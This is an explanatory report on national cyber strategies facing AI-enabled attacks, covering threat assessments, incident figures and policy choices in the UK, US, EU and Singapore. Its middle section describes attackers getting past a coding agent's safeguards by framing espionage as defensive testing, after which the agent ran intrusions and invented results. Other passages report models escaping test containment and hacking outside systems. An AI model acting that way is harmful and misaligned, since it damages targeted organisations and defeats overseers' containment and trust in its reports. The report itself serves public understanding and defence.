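# Securing countries against AI-enabled cyberattacks through national strategy and security testing

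## What national cyber strategies and AI-enabled attacks are

A national cyber strategy is a government's published plan for protecting its own computer systems, its economy and its essential services from cyberattack. The United Kingdom issued its first five-year strategy in 2011, and for most of the time since then, national strategies have dealt with human attackers such as criminal groups, foreign intelligence services and political activists. An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack in which an AI model does some of the attacker's work, whether it writes one deceptive email or runs most of the operation. AI models can now find flaws in software and carry out many steps of an attack with little human help. In October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits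 Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### An intrusion from first access to damage

Cyberattacks usually happen in several stages, and at each stage defenders have a chance to prevent the next. The UK government's *National Cyber Security Strategy 2016-2021* (2016) includes a case study of a good example, the 2015 attack on two Ukrainian electricity distribution companies.

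An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information about the target, maps its network and probes it for weak points. The attacker then gains a first point of access. In the Ukrainian case, the attackers sent phishing emails, which pretend to come from a trusted sender, at least six months before the blackout. The attached Office documents carried malware (malicious software). The malware probably let the attackers collect login details, which they used to take direct remote control of parts of the network. On 23 December 2015 they used that control to cause the blackout; the malware itself probably did not open the circuit breakers. The attack disrupted more than 50 substations and affected more than 220,000 consumers, and the region reportedly had no power for several hours. Other intruders have different aims. Spies copy files and try to stay unnoticed,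 while criminals often plant ransomware, which locks the victim's files until the victim pays.

Besides email, attackers can get in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration. The software's maker fixes it with a patch, a change to the program, but a patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it also shows attackers where to look. Users are often slow to install patches. The UK government's 2016 strategy quotes a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that 99.9% of exploited vulnerabilities were exploited more than a year after they were published. It also quotes a survey by the network equipment maker Cisco, in which 106,000 of 115,000 devices ran software with known vulnerabilities. The hardest case is legacy systems, old technology still in use that is difficult or impossible to patch, sometimes because the maker has stopped supporting it. Ten years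 after that strategy, most successful attacks still use known vulnerabilities, weak login details and the deception of staff, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a trade association's summary of the yearly report by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that leads on the UK's cyber defence.

Monitoring is the defence against an intruder who is already inside the network. People and software watch for unusual logins, commands or movements of data, and somebody responds when an alarm goes off. In Ukraine, the defenders had about six months to notice the intruders between the first emails and the blackout.

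Power companies are part of a country's critical infrastructure, the systems that provide essential services such as power, water, health care and payments. Governments single these systems out because their failure harms people who have no dealings with the organisation attacked. But attacks on other organisations can also do national damage. In September 2025 a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted all its vehicle production for more than a month. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, according to The Record's *Launch of UK's National Cyber Action Plan delayed amid Labour leadership crisis* (2026). The UK set aside the same amount, not adjusted for inflation, for its entire five-year cyber strategy in 2016.

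### What an agent changes for an attacker

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can be useful for hacking even if its developers didn't build it for that, because the skills needed to repair a program overlap heavily with those needed to find its flaws. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a command line, where a user types instructions to a computer. The model proposes a command, the surrounding software (a "scaffold") runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next command, much as a human intruder would.

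The most important change may be how much skill an attacker needs. In 2016 the UK government judged that only a handful of states had the technical capability to seriously threaten the country's security and prosperity. It saw no substantive threat to the wider economy from "script kiddies", novices who run other people's attack programs. Both judgements assume that skill is scarce. A ready-made script tends to fail when the target differs from what its author expected, whereas an AI agent can read the error message and adapt. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes their progress from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to the first expert-level ones in 2025.

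AI also makes attacks cheaper, because computing time replaces some of the specialist's hours. This works directly against the 2016 strategy, which aimed to raise the cost of attacking anyone in the UK. Speed matters most between the publication of a flaw and the installation of its patch, because a delay that was tolerable when attackers needed weeks is dangerous when they need hours. An attacker can also run many copies of an agent at once and use some of them against small firms or local councils that would not have been worth an expert's time.

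None of this requires a new kind of attack. The NCSC expects AI mainly to speed up and multiply existing techniques, and none of the AI use it observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because the NCSC's observations cover only the AI use that investigators could see, and familiar techniques were enough to black out part of Ukraine.

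An attacker also needs access to a capable model. Developers put safeguards on the models they release by training them to refuse harmful requests and adding filters that block such requests. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, though some took far more effort than others. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so nobody can withdraw access later. In its report, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI used outside data to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If a gap of that size persists, a country has only months between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes generally available.

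### What a strategy is and which levers it has

In the United States, the White House issues the national strategy, and departments such as Defense, Justice and Homeland Security carry out much of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). In the UK, ministers publish the strategy for the whole government. Two British plans have similar names but different scopes. The *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers only public services, while the National Cyber Action Plan is meant to cover the wider economy. Ministers first promised the national plan for the end of 2025, and by late November 2026 officials were aiming for 9 December, according to Martin's *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (2026).

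A strategy states aims and priorities. It is not a law, so its effect depends on how the government then uses the policy tools it has.

Spending is the most direct of these. The UK's October 2026 budget gave £154 million to cyber defence, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. Governments can also use law to require or forbid actions, and the same announcement sets out a plan to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Guidance is voluntary. The British Cyber Essentials scheme, for example, lists five basic controls, including patching and control over who can log in, and certifies organisations that have them. Intelligence agencies can see preparations for attacks that no company could, and they warn organisations of imminent ransomware attacks through the NCSC's Early Warning service.

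Governments' remaining tools are diplomacy and offensive operations, both directed abroad. Through diplomacy, they try to agree on rules of conduct, coordinate sanctions and reach criminals in countries that will not extradite them. Offensive operations are intrusions into an opponent's systems intended to cause disruption, damage or destruction. Britain runs its own through a partnership between GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. In a June 2026 lecture, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, divided cyber activity into three spaces. Individual organisations defend the "near space", offensive action takes place in the "far space", and between them lies a "mid space" of shared cloud and telecoms infrastructure, which is mostly privately owned.

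A minister can fund a programme within a year, but legislation can take much longer. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for critical infrastructure, took more than four years to reach Parliament, and The Record reported in July 2026 that enforcement was not expected before 2028. In AISI's tests up to 2025, the length of cyber task that models could complete doubled roughly every eight months, a rate that would give about six doublings in four years.

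### How AI entered the strategies

The UK's 2016 strategy runs to about 80 pages and never mentions artificial intelligence. Its closest reference is a list of possible research topics that includes "big data analytics" and "autonomous systems", but its glossary defines an autonomous system as a group of internet networks whose routing one organisation controls. The developments that officials were to watch for future threats included digital currencies and internet-connected process controls.

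The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) is far shorter. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) counts about three pages of substance. AI appears in two of the strategy's six policy pillars. The White House plans to defend federal networks with AI-powered tools and to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI". The strategy treats AI as a tool to use, a technology to protect and a market in which to beat foreign rivals. It does not mention attackers who use AI to break in.

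British plans for automated defence show the same change. In 2016 the government proposed to block websites known to spread malware and to check that emails came from their stated senders. In 2026 it put £60 million into a national "Cyber Shield" that is to use agentic AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that he wanted Britain to be among the hardest countries to attack with AI (Eastern Eye, *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*).

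Change was more gradual in the years between. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also discussed emerging technologies. Much of the strategy, however, dealt with regulation and with making software companies liable for insecure products.

### A model's test score and harm to a country

A model's performance in a test doesn't by itself show whether a defended country will come to harm, and treating it as if it did causes a good deal of confusion.

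The simplest test is a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking exercise that the model solves by finding a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a larger exercise that uses a simulated network to practise or measure attacks and defences. Testers often report a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert hours, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They also set a token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, and a model with a small budget may look weaker than it is. Many exercises contain planted weaknesses and have no defenders. A hardened network has strong security controls and no planted weaknesses. Active defenders, human or AI, watch for attacks and respond to them. A red team comes closest to real conditions because it attacks an actual system, with the owner's permission. Even good tests leave much out, and AISI cautions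 that its own do not capture every factor behind real-world impact.

A theft from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, shows that a successful break-in can cause much less loss than the attacker intended. In February 2016 an attacker reached the bank's international payment system and ordered transfers worth $951 million. A test that scored only the break-in would have counted this as a complete success. The banking system stopped 30 of the transactions, worth $850 million, and five worth $101 million went through. The loss was serious, but it was about a tenth of what the attacker tried to take.

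A mediocre attacker can also do serious harm to a poorly defended victim. The UK government wrote in 2016 that whether an attack succeeds depends more often on the victim's vulnerability than on the attacker's ingenuity. Most attacks do not become national events. Of the 1,831 reports the NCSC received in its latest review year, it classed 80 as nationally significant. A model's higher test score therefore reflects only one factor in how much harm attacks cause. Harm also depends on who can get the model, how many systems are unpatched, whether anyone is monitoring them, and how quickly services recover.

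A government has to judge how attackers use AI now and decide how its strategy will respond. It needs to measure how well models can attack, and separately test whether defences hold against them. A strategy may outlast several generations of models, so the government must also prepare for models that do not exist yet. The tests need containment because frontier models have hacked outside organisations, including governments, during testing, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Someone must also decide who gets strong models first, so that defenders can use the head start to find and fix vulnerabilities across the country. Some vulnerabilities will be fixed too late, and some legacy systems will never be fixed, so essential services must be able to withstand an attack and keep running. Finally, the government has to judge which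 of these measures the evidence supports and what further evidence it needs to judge the rest.

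## Judging how attackers use AI now

A threat assessment is a government's judgement of who might attack the country, by what means and how likely an attack is. The officials who write these assessments rarely see attackers at work, so they combine incident reports, intelligence, disclosures by AI companies and test results, all of which are incomplete.

### What an assessment draws on

Incident reports come from victims. The NCSC received 1,831 in the year to 31 August 2026, of which 337 needed its help. Reports are good evidence of how intruders get in. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with attackers exploiting a public-facing application, exploiting a remote service, sending phishing messages or misusing a valid account, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. But a victim can seldom tell what software the attacker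 was running, and many victims never notice the intrusion or choose not to report it. The NCSC can have heard of only a tiny fraction of the breaches and attacks that businesses suffer. In the government's 2025/26 survey, 43% of businesses said that they had suffered one in the past year, mostly phishing, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*.

Intelligence agencies can sometimes watch attackers directly, which helps to show what they want. Horne said in his June 2026 lecture that hostile states were already establishing footholds in the technology behind critical infrastructure, to use in a future conflict, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. The NCSC has also observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open-source models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The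 agencies probably know most about the few states they follow closely and much less about small criminal groups. Most of the evidence stays secret, so outsiders have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

When an attacker uses an AI company's model over the internet, the company can read the attacker's instructions and the model's replies, a record that nobody else has. But the company can see only its own customers' activity, and it may not notice every attacker among them. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately leaves no such record.

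Tests show what a model can do, which may be well beyond what attackers are doing with it. AISI recently found that two OpenAI models could break into a simulated hardened network without human help. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that this did not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The result also did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, which a real attacker might be unable to do.

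### What "likely" and "highly likely" mean

British intelligence assessments use fixed ranges for terms of probability. "Likely" means a chance of about 55 to 75%, "highly likely" about 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more. A "realistic possibility" is a little under 50%. American agencies use a similar scale with slightly different limits. Confidence is separate from probability, so an analyst who attributes an attack "with high confidence" is describing how good the evidence is.

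In an earlier assessment, which ran to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would enable more states and other groups to break into networks. In its November 2026 review, the NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations and somebody will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure.

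Public summaries often change the exact wording of forecasts. In his June lecture Horne said it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known vulnerabilities in the legacy technology of critical infrastructure. RUSI, which hosted the lecture, wrote "likely" in its summary, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, and added that this would happen "at scale". The summary gives a lower probability for a more serious event. In November techUK also changed "highly likely" to "likely" when it reported the ransomware forecast. A reader who knows the probability scale would take either change to mean a drop of about 20 percentage points.

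Even the correct wording may make the forecast sound more alarming than it is. A single ransomware attack on a water company would fulfil the forecast about malware, even if total ransomware damage had not grown, though someone would have to establish that the malware used AI. Other official phrases, such as Horne's "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents, are not on the scale.

The NCSC also described a pessimistic scenario for 2028, in which powerful AI tools reach inexperienced attackers as well as state groups, and attacks become far more numerous and complex (reported by the Ukrainian news site Новини.LIVE in *Росія та Китай посилять кібератаки за допомогою ШІ до 2028 року*). Such a scenario is something to plan for, but it has no stated probability.

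### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, disclosed that spies had used its coding agent to run much of an espionage campaign. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the campaign the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory.

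The operators built software that divided the operation into tasks and passed them to the agent. They got past its safeguards by deceiving it into treating the work as defensive security testing. The agent then scouted the targets, found and exploited vulnerabilities, collected login details and moved between machines inside the networks. It also sorted the stolen data and wrote up its own activity. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators stepped in at a few decision points.

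The campaign targeted roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a few. The agent often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work by hand. Independent analysts pointed out that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. They saw the novelty in the coordination and volume.

The figure of 80 to 90% is the AI's share of the work, and the rest included decisions without which the campaign would have stopped. It is also an estimate by Anthropic, which sells the model and was the only party with the full logs. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some of the AI industry's announcements about dangerous models spread "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt" in a race for attention and investment. But much of Anthropic's account was unflattering to the company, including that its safeguards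 had failed to stop the operators at the outset and that its agent had made things up. The broad outline is therefore believable, though the percentage is only a rough guide.

### How investigators decide that an attack used AI

Anthropic could see the attackers' side of the campaign. An investigator at a hacked company usually has only the commands, files and login records the intruder left behind, and a command from an AI agent looks the same as one a person typed.

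Investigators can sometimes confirm that an attacker used AI by examining the attacker's software. Ukrainian authorities identified malware called LameHug, linked to the Russian group APT28, that used a language model to generate its attack commands. Anyone who recovers such a program can find the code that contacts the model. This evidence is strong, but it exists only when the malware itself uses a model. An AI agent that directs the attack from the attacker's computer leaves no such code on the victim's computer.

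Otherwise investigators have to infer AI use from how attackers behave. According to ITPro, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, or about 18 organisations a day. Speed alone is weak evidence, because ordinary scripts have long been able to probe thousands of machines in an hour. It is stronger evidence if the intruder also adapts to each network, which used to take a skilled person's time. Odd mistakes, such as repeatedly trying login details that never existed, are another clue. A well-written phishing email is hardly a clue, because many criminals write well or pay someone who does.

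Accounts of how attackers use AI can understate or overstate its role. Investigators miss cases because they mostly can't see private use of downloaded models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the NCSC found the attack activity of current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, which suggests that investigators are catching the clumsier cases. But a hacked company may prefer to blame AI rather than an old password, and security companies have a reason to overstate AI's role because they sell products to defend against it.

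The label "AI-enabled attack" is also broad. It covers both a criminal who asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in one email and a group that handed most of an operation to AI. Some incidents have no attacker in the usual sense, as when OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and reached another company's systems. A simple count of these attacks therefore means little. An agency would learn more by recording the stage at which AI helped, the work that people still did, and the evidence for both. It could also measure how quickly attackers exploit a vulnerability after its patch comes out. That interval matters to defenders whatever tools attackers use, and it can be measured without guessing whether AI was involved.

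### The warnings of 2026

On 22 June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about frontier models. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the agencies expected that ordinary criminal groups would soon have access to models able to help a non-expert coordinate a complex intrusion. The five countries' cyber agencies publish joint advisories fairly often, including one in 2023 about Chinese intruders in American infrastructure, though the former intelligence official who wrote the piece couldn't recall another joint public warning and took the unanimity as a message in itself. The warning's content is therefore more important than the fact that all five countries signed it.

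By early November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in its kernel, the core of the operating system, in one month. Yet experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The increase in patches is ambiguous evidence. It shows that people can now find flaws much faster, but it includes only flaws that the software's maker found or learned of in time to write a fix.

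Three weeks later the NCSC's account had changed. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to stronger ones. The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. The two November statements may be compatible, because investigators often need weeks to work out what happened in an intrusion, so a rise that begins in September may become clear only in November.

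Reported breaches in Japan rose sharply in the same season. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the spring rate per day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but only the increase in reports is established. A single flaw in a popular program can produce hundreds of reports within days, whatever tools the attackers used. Breaches may also be reported some time after they happen.

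On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Targeting a power company does not necessarily mean breaching its systems or cutting off electricity. The evidence that attacks increased is fairly strong, because agencies of two governments independently date a rise or a new campaign to early autumn, and breach reports in a third country jumped at about that time. It is much harder to tell how much of the increase would have happened without AI.

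### Why the incident counts do not show a trend

The NCSC's annual figures seem to show the opposite. In October 2025 the NCSC reported 204 "nationally significant" incidents in its latest review year, 130% more than the year before, but a year later the number was down to 80. British politicians and newspapers could reasonably take the 2025 rise as a sign of a growing threat.

| Review year (September to August) | Incidents that needed NCSC support | Nationally significant | Share |
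|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2024–25 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2025–26 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

The counts for the first two years come from the NCSC and Infosecurity Magazine, and the shares are calculated from the counts. The NCSC supported almost the same number of incidents in both years, so the jump to 204 came entirely from rating more of them "nationally significant", which in the 2025 review meant the top three severity categories. Either the 2024–25 incidents were unusually severe, or the NCSC graded them differently from incidents in the years before and after.

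It is still unclear whether the definition changed before the count of 80. ITPro gives the new figure without the old one and mentions neither a fall nor a change of method. Until this is known, the two numbers don't show that the threat has fallen by 61%, just as the earlier rise didn't show that it had more than doubled the year before. The total number of reports rose by 6%, from 1,727 to 1,831. The NCSC could settle the question by grading both years' incidents under the same rules and publishing the number in each category.

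Neither figure covers the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC dates from September 2026, because the latest review year ended on 31 August. The count also doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that did not, and it gives every incident the same weight, however much damage it did. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the company about £196 million directly, and the NCSC said it contributed to the UK's growth of only 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026).

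Another of the NCSC's figures shows how easily a count can be misreported. Horne said in June that the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that about 75% of them were believed to be the work of states. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* attributed all 200 to hostile states and placed them between January and May. That rate would mean 480 a year on infrastructure alone, more than the 337 incidents of every kind that needed the NCSC's support in its latest review year.

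Small numbers also make trends hard to judge. In New Zealand, incidents that needed specialist help fell by 14% to 77 in the first quarter of 2026, while reported direct losses rose by 76% to NZ$5.6 million. NCSC New Zealand, the country's cyber security agency, reported three "highly significant" incidents that quarter, the first at that level since 2021/22. In the next quarter there was one, and reported losses fell by about half. The threat over these six months could therefore appear to be rising or falling, depending on the measure chosen. NCSC New Zealand publishes the number of incidents at each level of severity, so readers can at least see which part of the total has changed.

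### Whether AI has brought new kinds of attack

The NCSC believes that AI has exposed old weaknesses and that attackers use it to exploit them faster. Even state-linked intruders often got in through vulnerabilities that organisations could have patched but hadn't, and people still play an important part in running the operations. Horne expects the unprecedented rise because organisations have tolerated so many vulnerabilities for so long.

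Sceptics accept the same facts but see less danger in them. Outside experts who examined the models behind the five-country warning argued that the models were not a wholly new threat, and the agencies themselves recommended familiar remedies, such as faster patching and tighter control over who can log in. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the campaigns observed so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They conclude that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security.

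One reply is that a large enough change in speed and cost has much the same effect as a new weapon. The Cipher Brief applies this argument to defensive planning, saying that a three-year plan may be out of date before its first review because its writers assumed that only a capable organisation could carry out a capable intrusion.

A second reply is that AI can find flaws that nobody knew about, and even a well-run organisation cannot install a patch that does not exist. Woodward and Rogoyski relate Anthropic's account that an early version of its strongest model, unaided, discovered critical flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers. Models also found a route into AISI's simulated hardened network, although the testers had planted none. Both results come from developers and testers, though, and the attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn were preventable.

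A few techniques could fairly be called new. The LameHug malware gets its commands from a model while it runs, so defenders who search for a fixed list of commands have less to look for. Attackers have also planted malicious code in public software collections, where victims' AI coding agents pick it up and spread it into other programs, giving the attackers a way in. The purposes of these attacks are not new, so whether they count as new classes of attack or new versions of old ones depends on how the classes are defined.

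The more useful question for a government is whether ordinary good security still stops attackers who have AI. It would have stopped most of the attacks seen up to November 2026 if the victims had practised it, and the NCSC and the sceptics agree on this. The strongest evidence against this view comes from a simulation with no capable security team watching. A confirmed series of intrusions into well-patched and well-monitored organisations, using flaws that an attacker's AI model had found, would be good reason to change the assessment.

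## Deciding what a national strategy does about AI

A government that expects more AI-enabled attacks has to choose whom to act against, whom to protect first, which AI models to use, how much to require of private companies, and how long to follow its plan. In 2026 the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the European Union made these choices differently, although they face much the same attackers.

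A country can have a strategy and still be badly prepared. When a ransomware campaign hit Costa Rica in 2022, the response across ten public institutions cost about 14 times their combined cybersecurity spending the year before. The government already had a strategy, a ministry in charge and an incident response team, and auditors had flagged the ministry that later failed. But the country lacked sufficient funding, an operational plan and an enforceable duty to report incidents, according to a report by the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organisation, described in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026).

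The European Union has a milder version of the same problem. Its governments seem to find it easier to adopt a policy than to staff it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, scores member states from 0 to 100 on their cyber capabilities. According to InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026), nearly all governments reported an advanced level in managing the supply-chain risks of important organisations, and this area scored about 90. But the organisations themselves generally said they were unprepared to manage those risks. Incident response teams scored only about 55.

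### Deterring attackers or hardening targets

Deterrence aims to make attackers lose more than they gain, through sanctions, arrests or operations against their own systems, while hardening aims to make attacks fail.

The Trump administration's March 2026 strategy gives deterrence the most prominent place. The first of its six pillars, "Shape Adversary Behavior", covers offensive operations and incentives for private companies to find and disrupt hostile networks. The White House adds that it will not limit its responses to cyberspace. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, explained in a talk that "there are too many points of exposure to just play defense all day", as reported in GovCIO Media's *National Cyber Strategy Moves Beyond Reactive Cyber Defense*. A defender has to protect thousands of systems, whereas a criminal group may depend on a few servers and payment channels.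 Taking those down protects all of the group's potential victims at once, even if it deters no one.

AI makes deterrence harder because downloaded models let many small groups carry out attacks they would once have lacked the skill for. Threats of retaliation work less well against these groups than against a few identifiable opponents with something to lose, such as foreign intelligence services. Some intrusions also have no hostile intent, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open-source AI models, in July 2026. No threat of retaliation would have stopped the agents, but better-secured systems might have.

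Involving private companies in disrupting attackers also raises legal problems. The Congressional Research Service asks who would vet the companies, who would approve their targets, and what protection they would have from lawsuits. Under the previous strategy, companies were to work with the government against attackers and build safer products. The 2026 text suggests that they may take on attackers directly and independently. Attackers often work through somebody else's hacked computer, so a company that strikes back may damage another victim's system. An AI agent could repeat that mistake many times before a person noticed.

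Hardening works against any attacker, whether a state, a criminal or a runaway agent, but it is expensive, never ends, and depends on thousands of organisations that the government doesn't run. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw in autumn 2026, so for those attacks the evidence favours hardening over offensive operations. Offensive operations are probably more useful against states that are already placing footholds in infrastructure, since those intruders are few, patient and hard to keep out.

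No government relies on one approach alone. The other pillars of the American strategy cover regulation, federal networks, critical infrastructure, emerging technologies and the workforce. The White House plans to give federal networks "zero-trust architecture", which checks every request, even those from inside the network, and encryption that future quantum computers could not break. It intends to use AI for both. AI tools are to "detect, divert, and deceive" intruders, and AI agents are to help disrupt opponents and defend networks. The Congressional Research Service finds that each pillar resembles earlier administrations' policies. It also notes that the current administration has rescinded some Biden-era measures that pursued the same improvements to federal networks.

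### Building models or adapting the best available

Defenders need capable models to find flaws before attackers do, but most countries have no company that makes such models. Their governments can pay for a domestic model or learn to use foreign ones.

The argument for a country building its own AI models is that it could lose access to foreign ones. The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026) reports that, according to the minister Tan Kiat How, Singapore's government had no direct access in May 2026 to Mythos, an Anthropic model that AISI had found better at assisting complex cyberattacks than other widely used tools. A supplier's government can also restrict access. *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, describes American export controls on advanced models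 as a further reminder to Europe to develop its own. In its July 2026 *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use the strongest models.

On 29 October 2026, Canada published its first national security strategy in more than two decades, which lists frontier AI among the challenges the country must withstand. The same day, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a $1.6 billion public investment in Cohere, a Canadian frontier AI developer, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s new national security strategy puts tech front and centre*. That is several times what the UK has set aside for its whole public-sector cyber plan, but the investment also serves industrial policy, so cyber defence need not justify all of it.

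Under its Cybersecurity Strategy 2026, Singapore's government invests in evaluating and adapting AI models instead of building its own. The country's Cyber Security Agency announced the strategy, the third national one, on 13 October (CSA, 2026). The agency had planned a review for that year because of AI-enabled threats, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). In April, K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, had described the government's approach as "sovereign AI", including investment in domestic infrastructure, according to MLex's *Singapore pushes 'sovereign AI' strategy as cyber threats accelerate* (2026). The two positions are compatible because a government can own the computers that run a model, and keep its sensitive data on them, without having trained the model.

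The main argument for adapting an existing model instead of building one is that a domestic model has to stay close to the frontier to be worth having. If it falls a year behind, the country has paid for it and still needs a foreign model to find the flaws that attackers' models can find. A weaker model is good enough for much routine work, such as locating known vulnerabilities in a hospital's network, and the European Commission recommends using models that are already available, including open-source ones, for this. An open-weight model also protects a country from having its access cut off.

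The Commission is trying to do both. By the end of 2026, it aims to publish a "Blueprint" with ENISA on how developers can give European organisations access to models with strong cyber abilities. The Blueprint is to include emergency steps in case a company or foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. The EU is spending €200 million on European AI for cybersecurity through two existing research and technology programmes, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026). The Commission says that building Europe's own frontier capacity would need "urgent, large scale equity investment", which suggests it doesn't regard €200 million as enough.

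Whether a government buys a model or builds one, it needs to be able to test what the model can do and where it fails. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The Commission plans a European evaluation capacity for 2027 and a separate platform where operators of critical infrastructure can try out defensive uses of AI in simulated networks. Participants are to pay their own costs and bring their own access to models, so the platform will not help an organisation that a developer has refused access. For a small country with limited money, Singapore's choice looks sounder, provided that the country keeps usable open-weight models in reserve.

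### Binding companies by law or relying on agreement

A government can place duties on operators of essential services, software makers, and developers of AI models. The EU has laws for all three. Its NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity in 18 sectors, from energy to food. The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, requires makers of software and hardware to build in security and manage vulnerabilities for as long as a product is in use. Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk that somebody uses a model for cyberattacks.

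Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties on model developers. It can demand information, evaluate models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Revera's *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan* points out that the July action plan creates no new obligations. The plan mainly sets out how the Commission will apply existing law to AI. The Commission could rely on existing law because the EU had written it broadly and before the strongest models appeared.

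Laws seem to make organisations spend money on cybersecurity. According to InfoCom, organisations in critical sectors told ENISA that they invest in it mainly to comply with regulation. These are the organisations' own accounts, and they don't show whether the spending makes them safer. A company that mainly wants to satisfy an inspector may buy whatever the rules list, even if its worst weakness is somewhere else.

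The White House similarly writes that cyber defence "should not be reduced to a costly checklist". It plans to simplify existing rules so that companies can adapt faster. Neither the strategy nor the executive order on cybercrime issued the same day adds regulatory duties for universities, according to *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, an analysis by EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education. Voluntary arrangements are also faster, and a company may tell the government more about a breach if it doesn't expect a fine. But the companies that most need to improve have the least reason to sign up, and customers often can't tell which companies those are.

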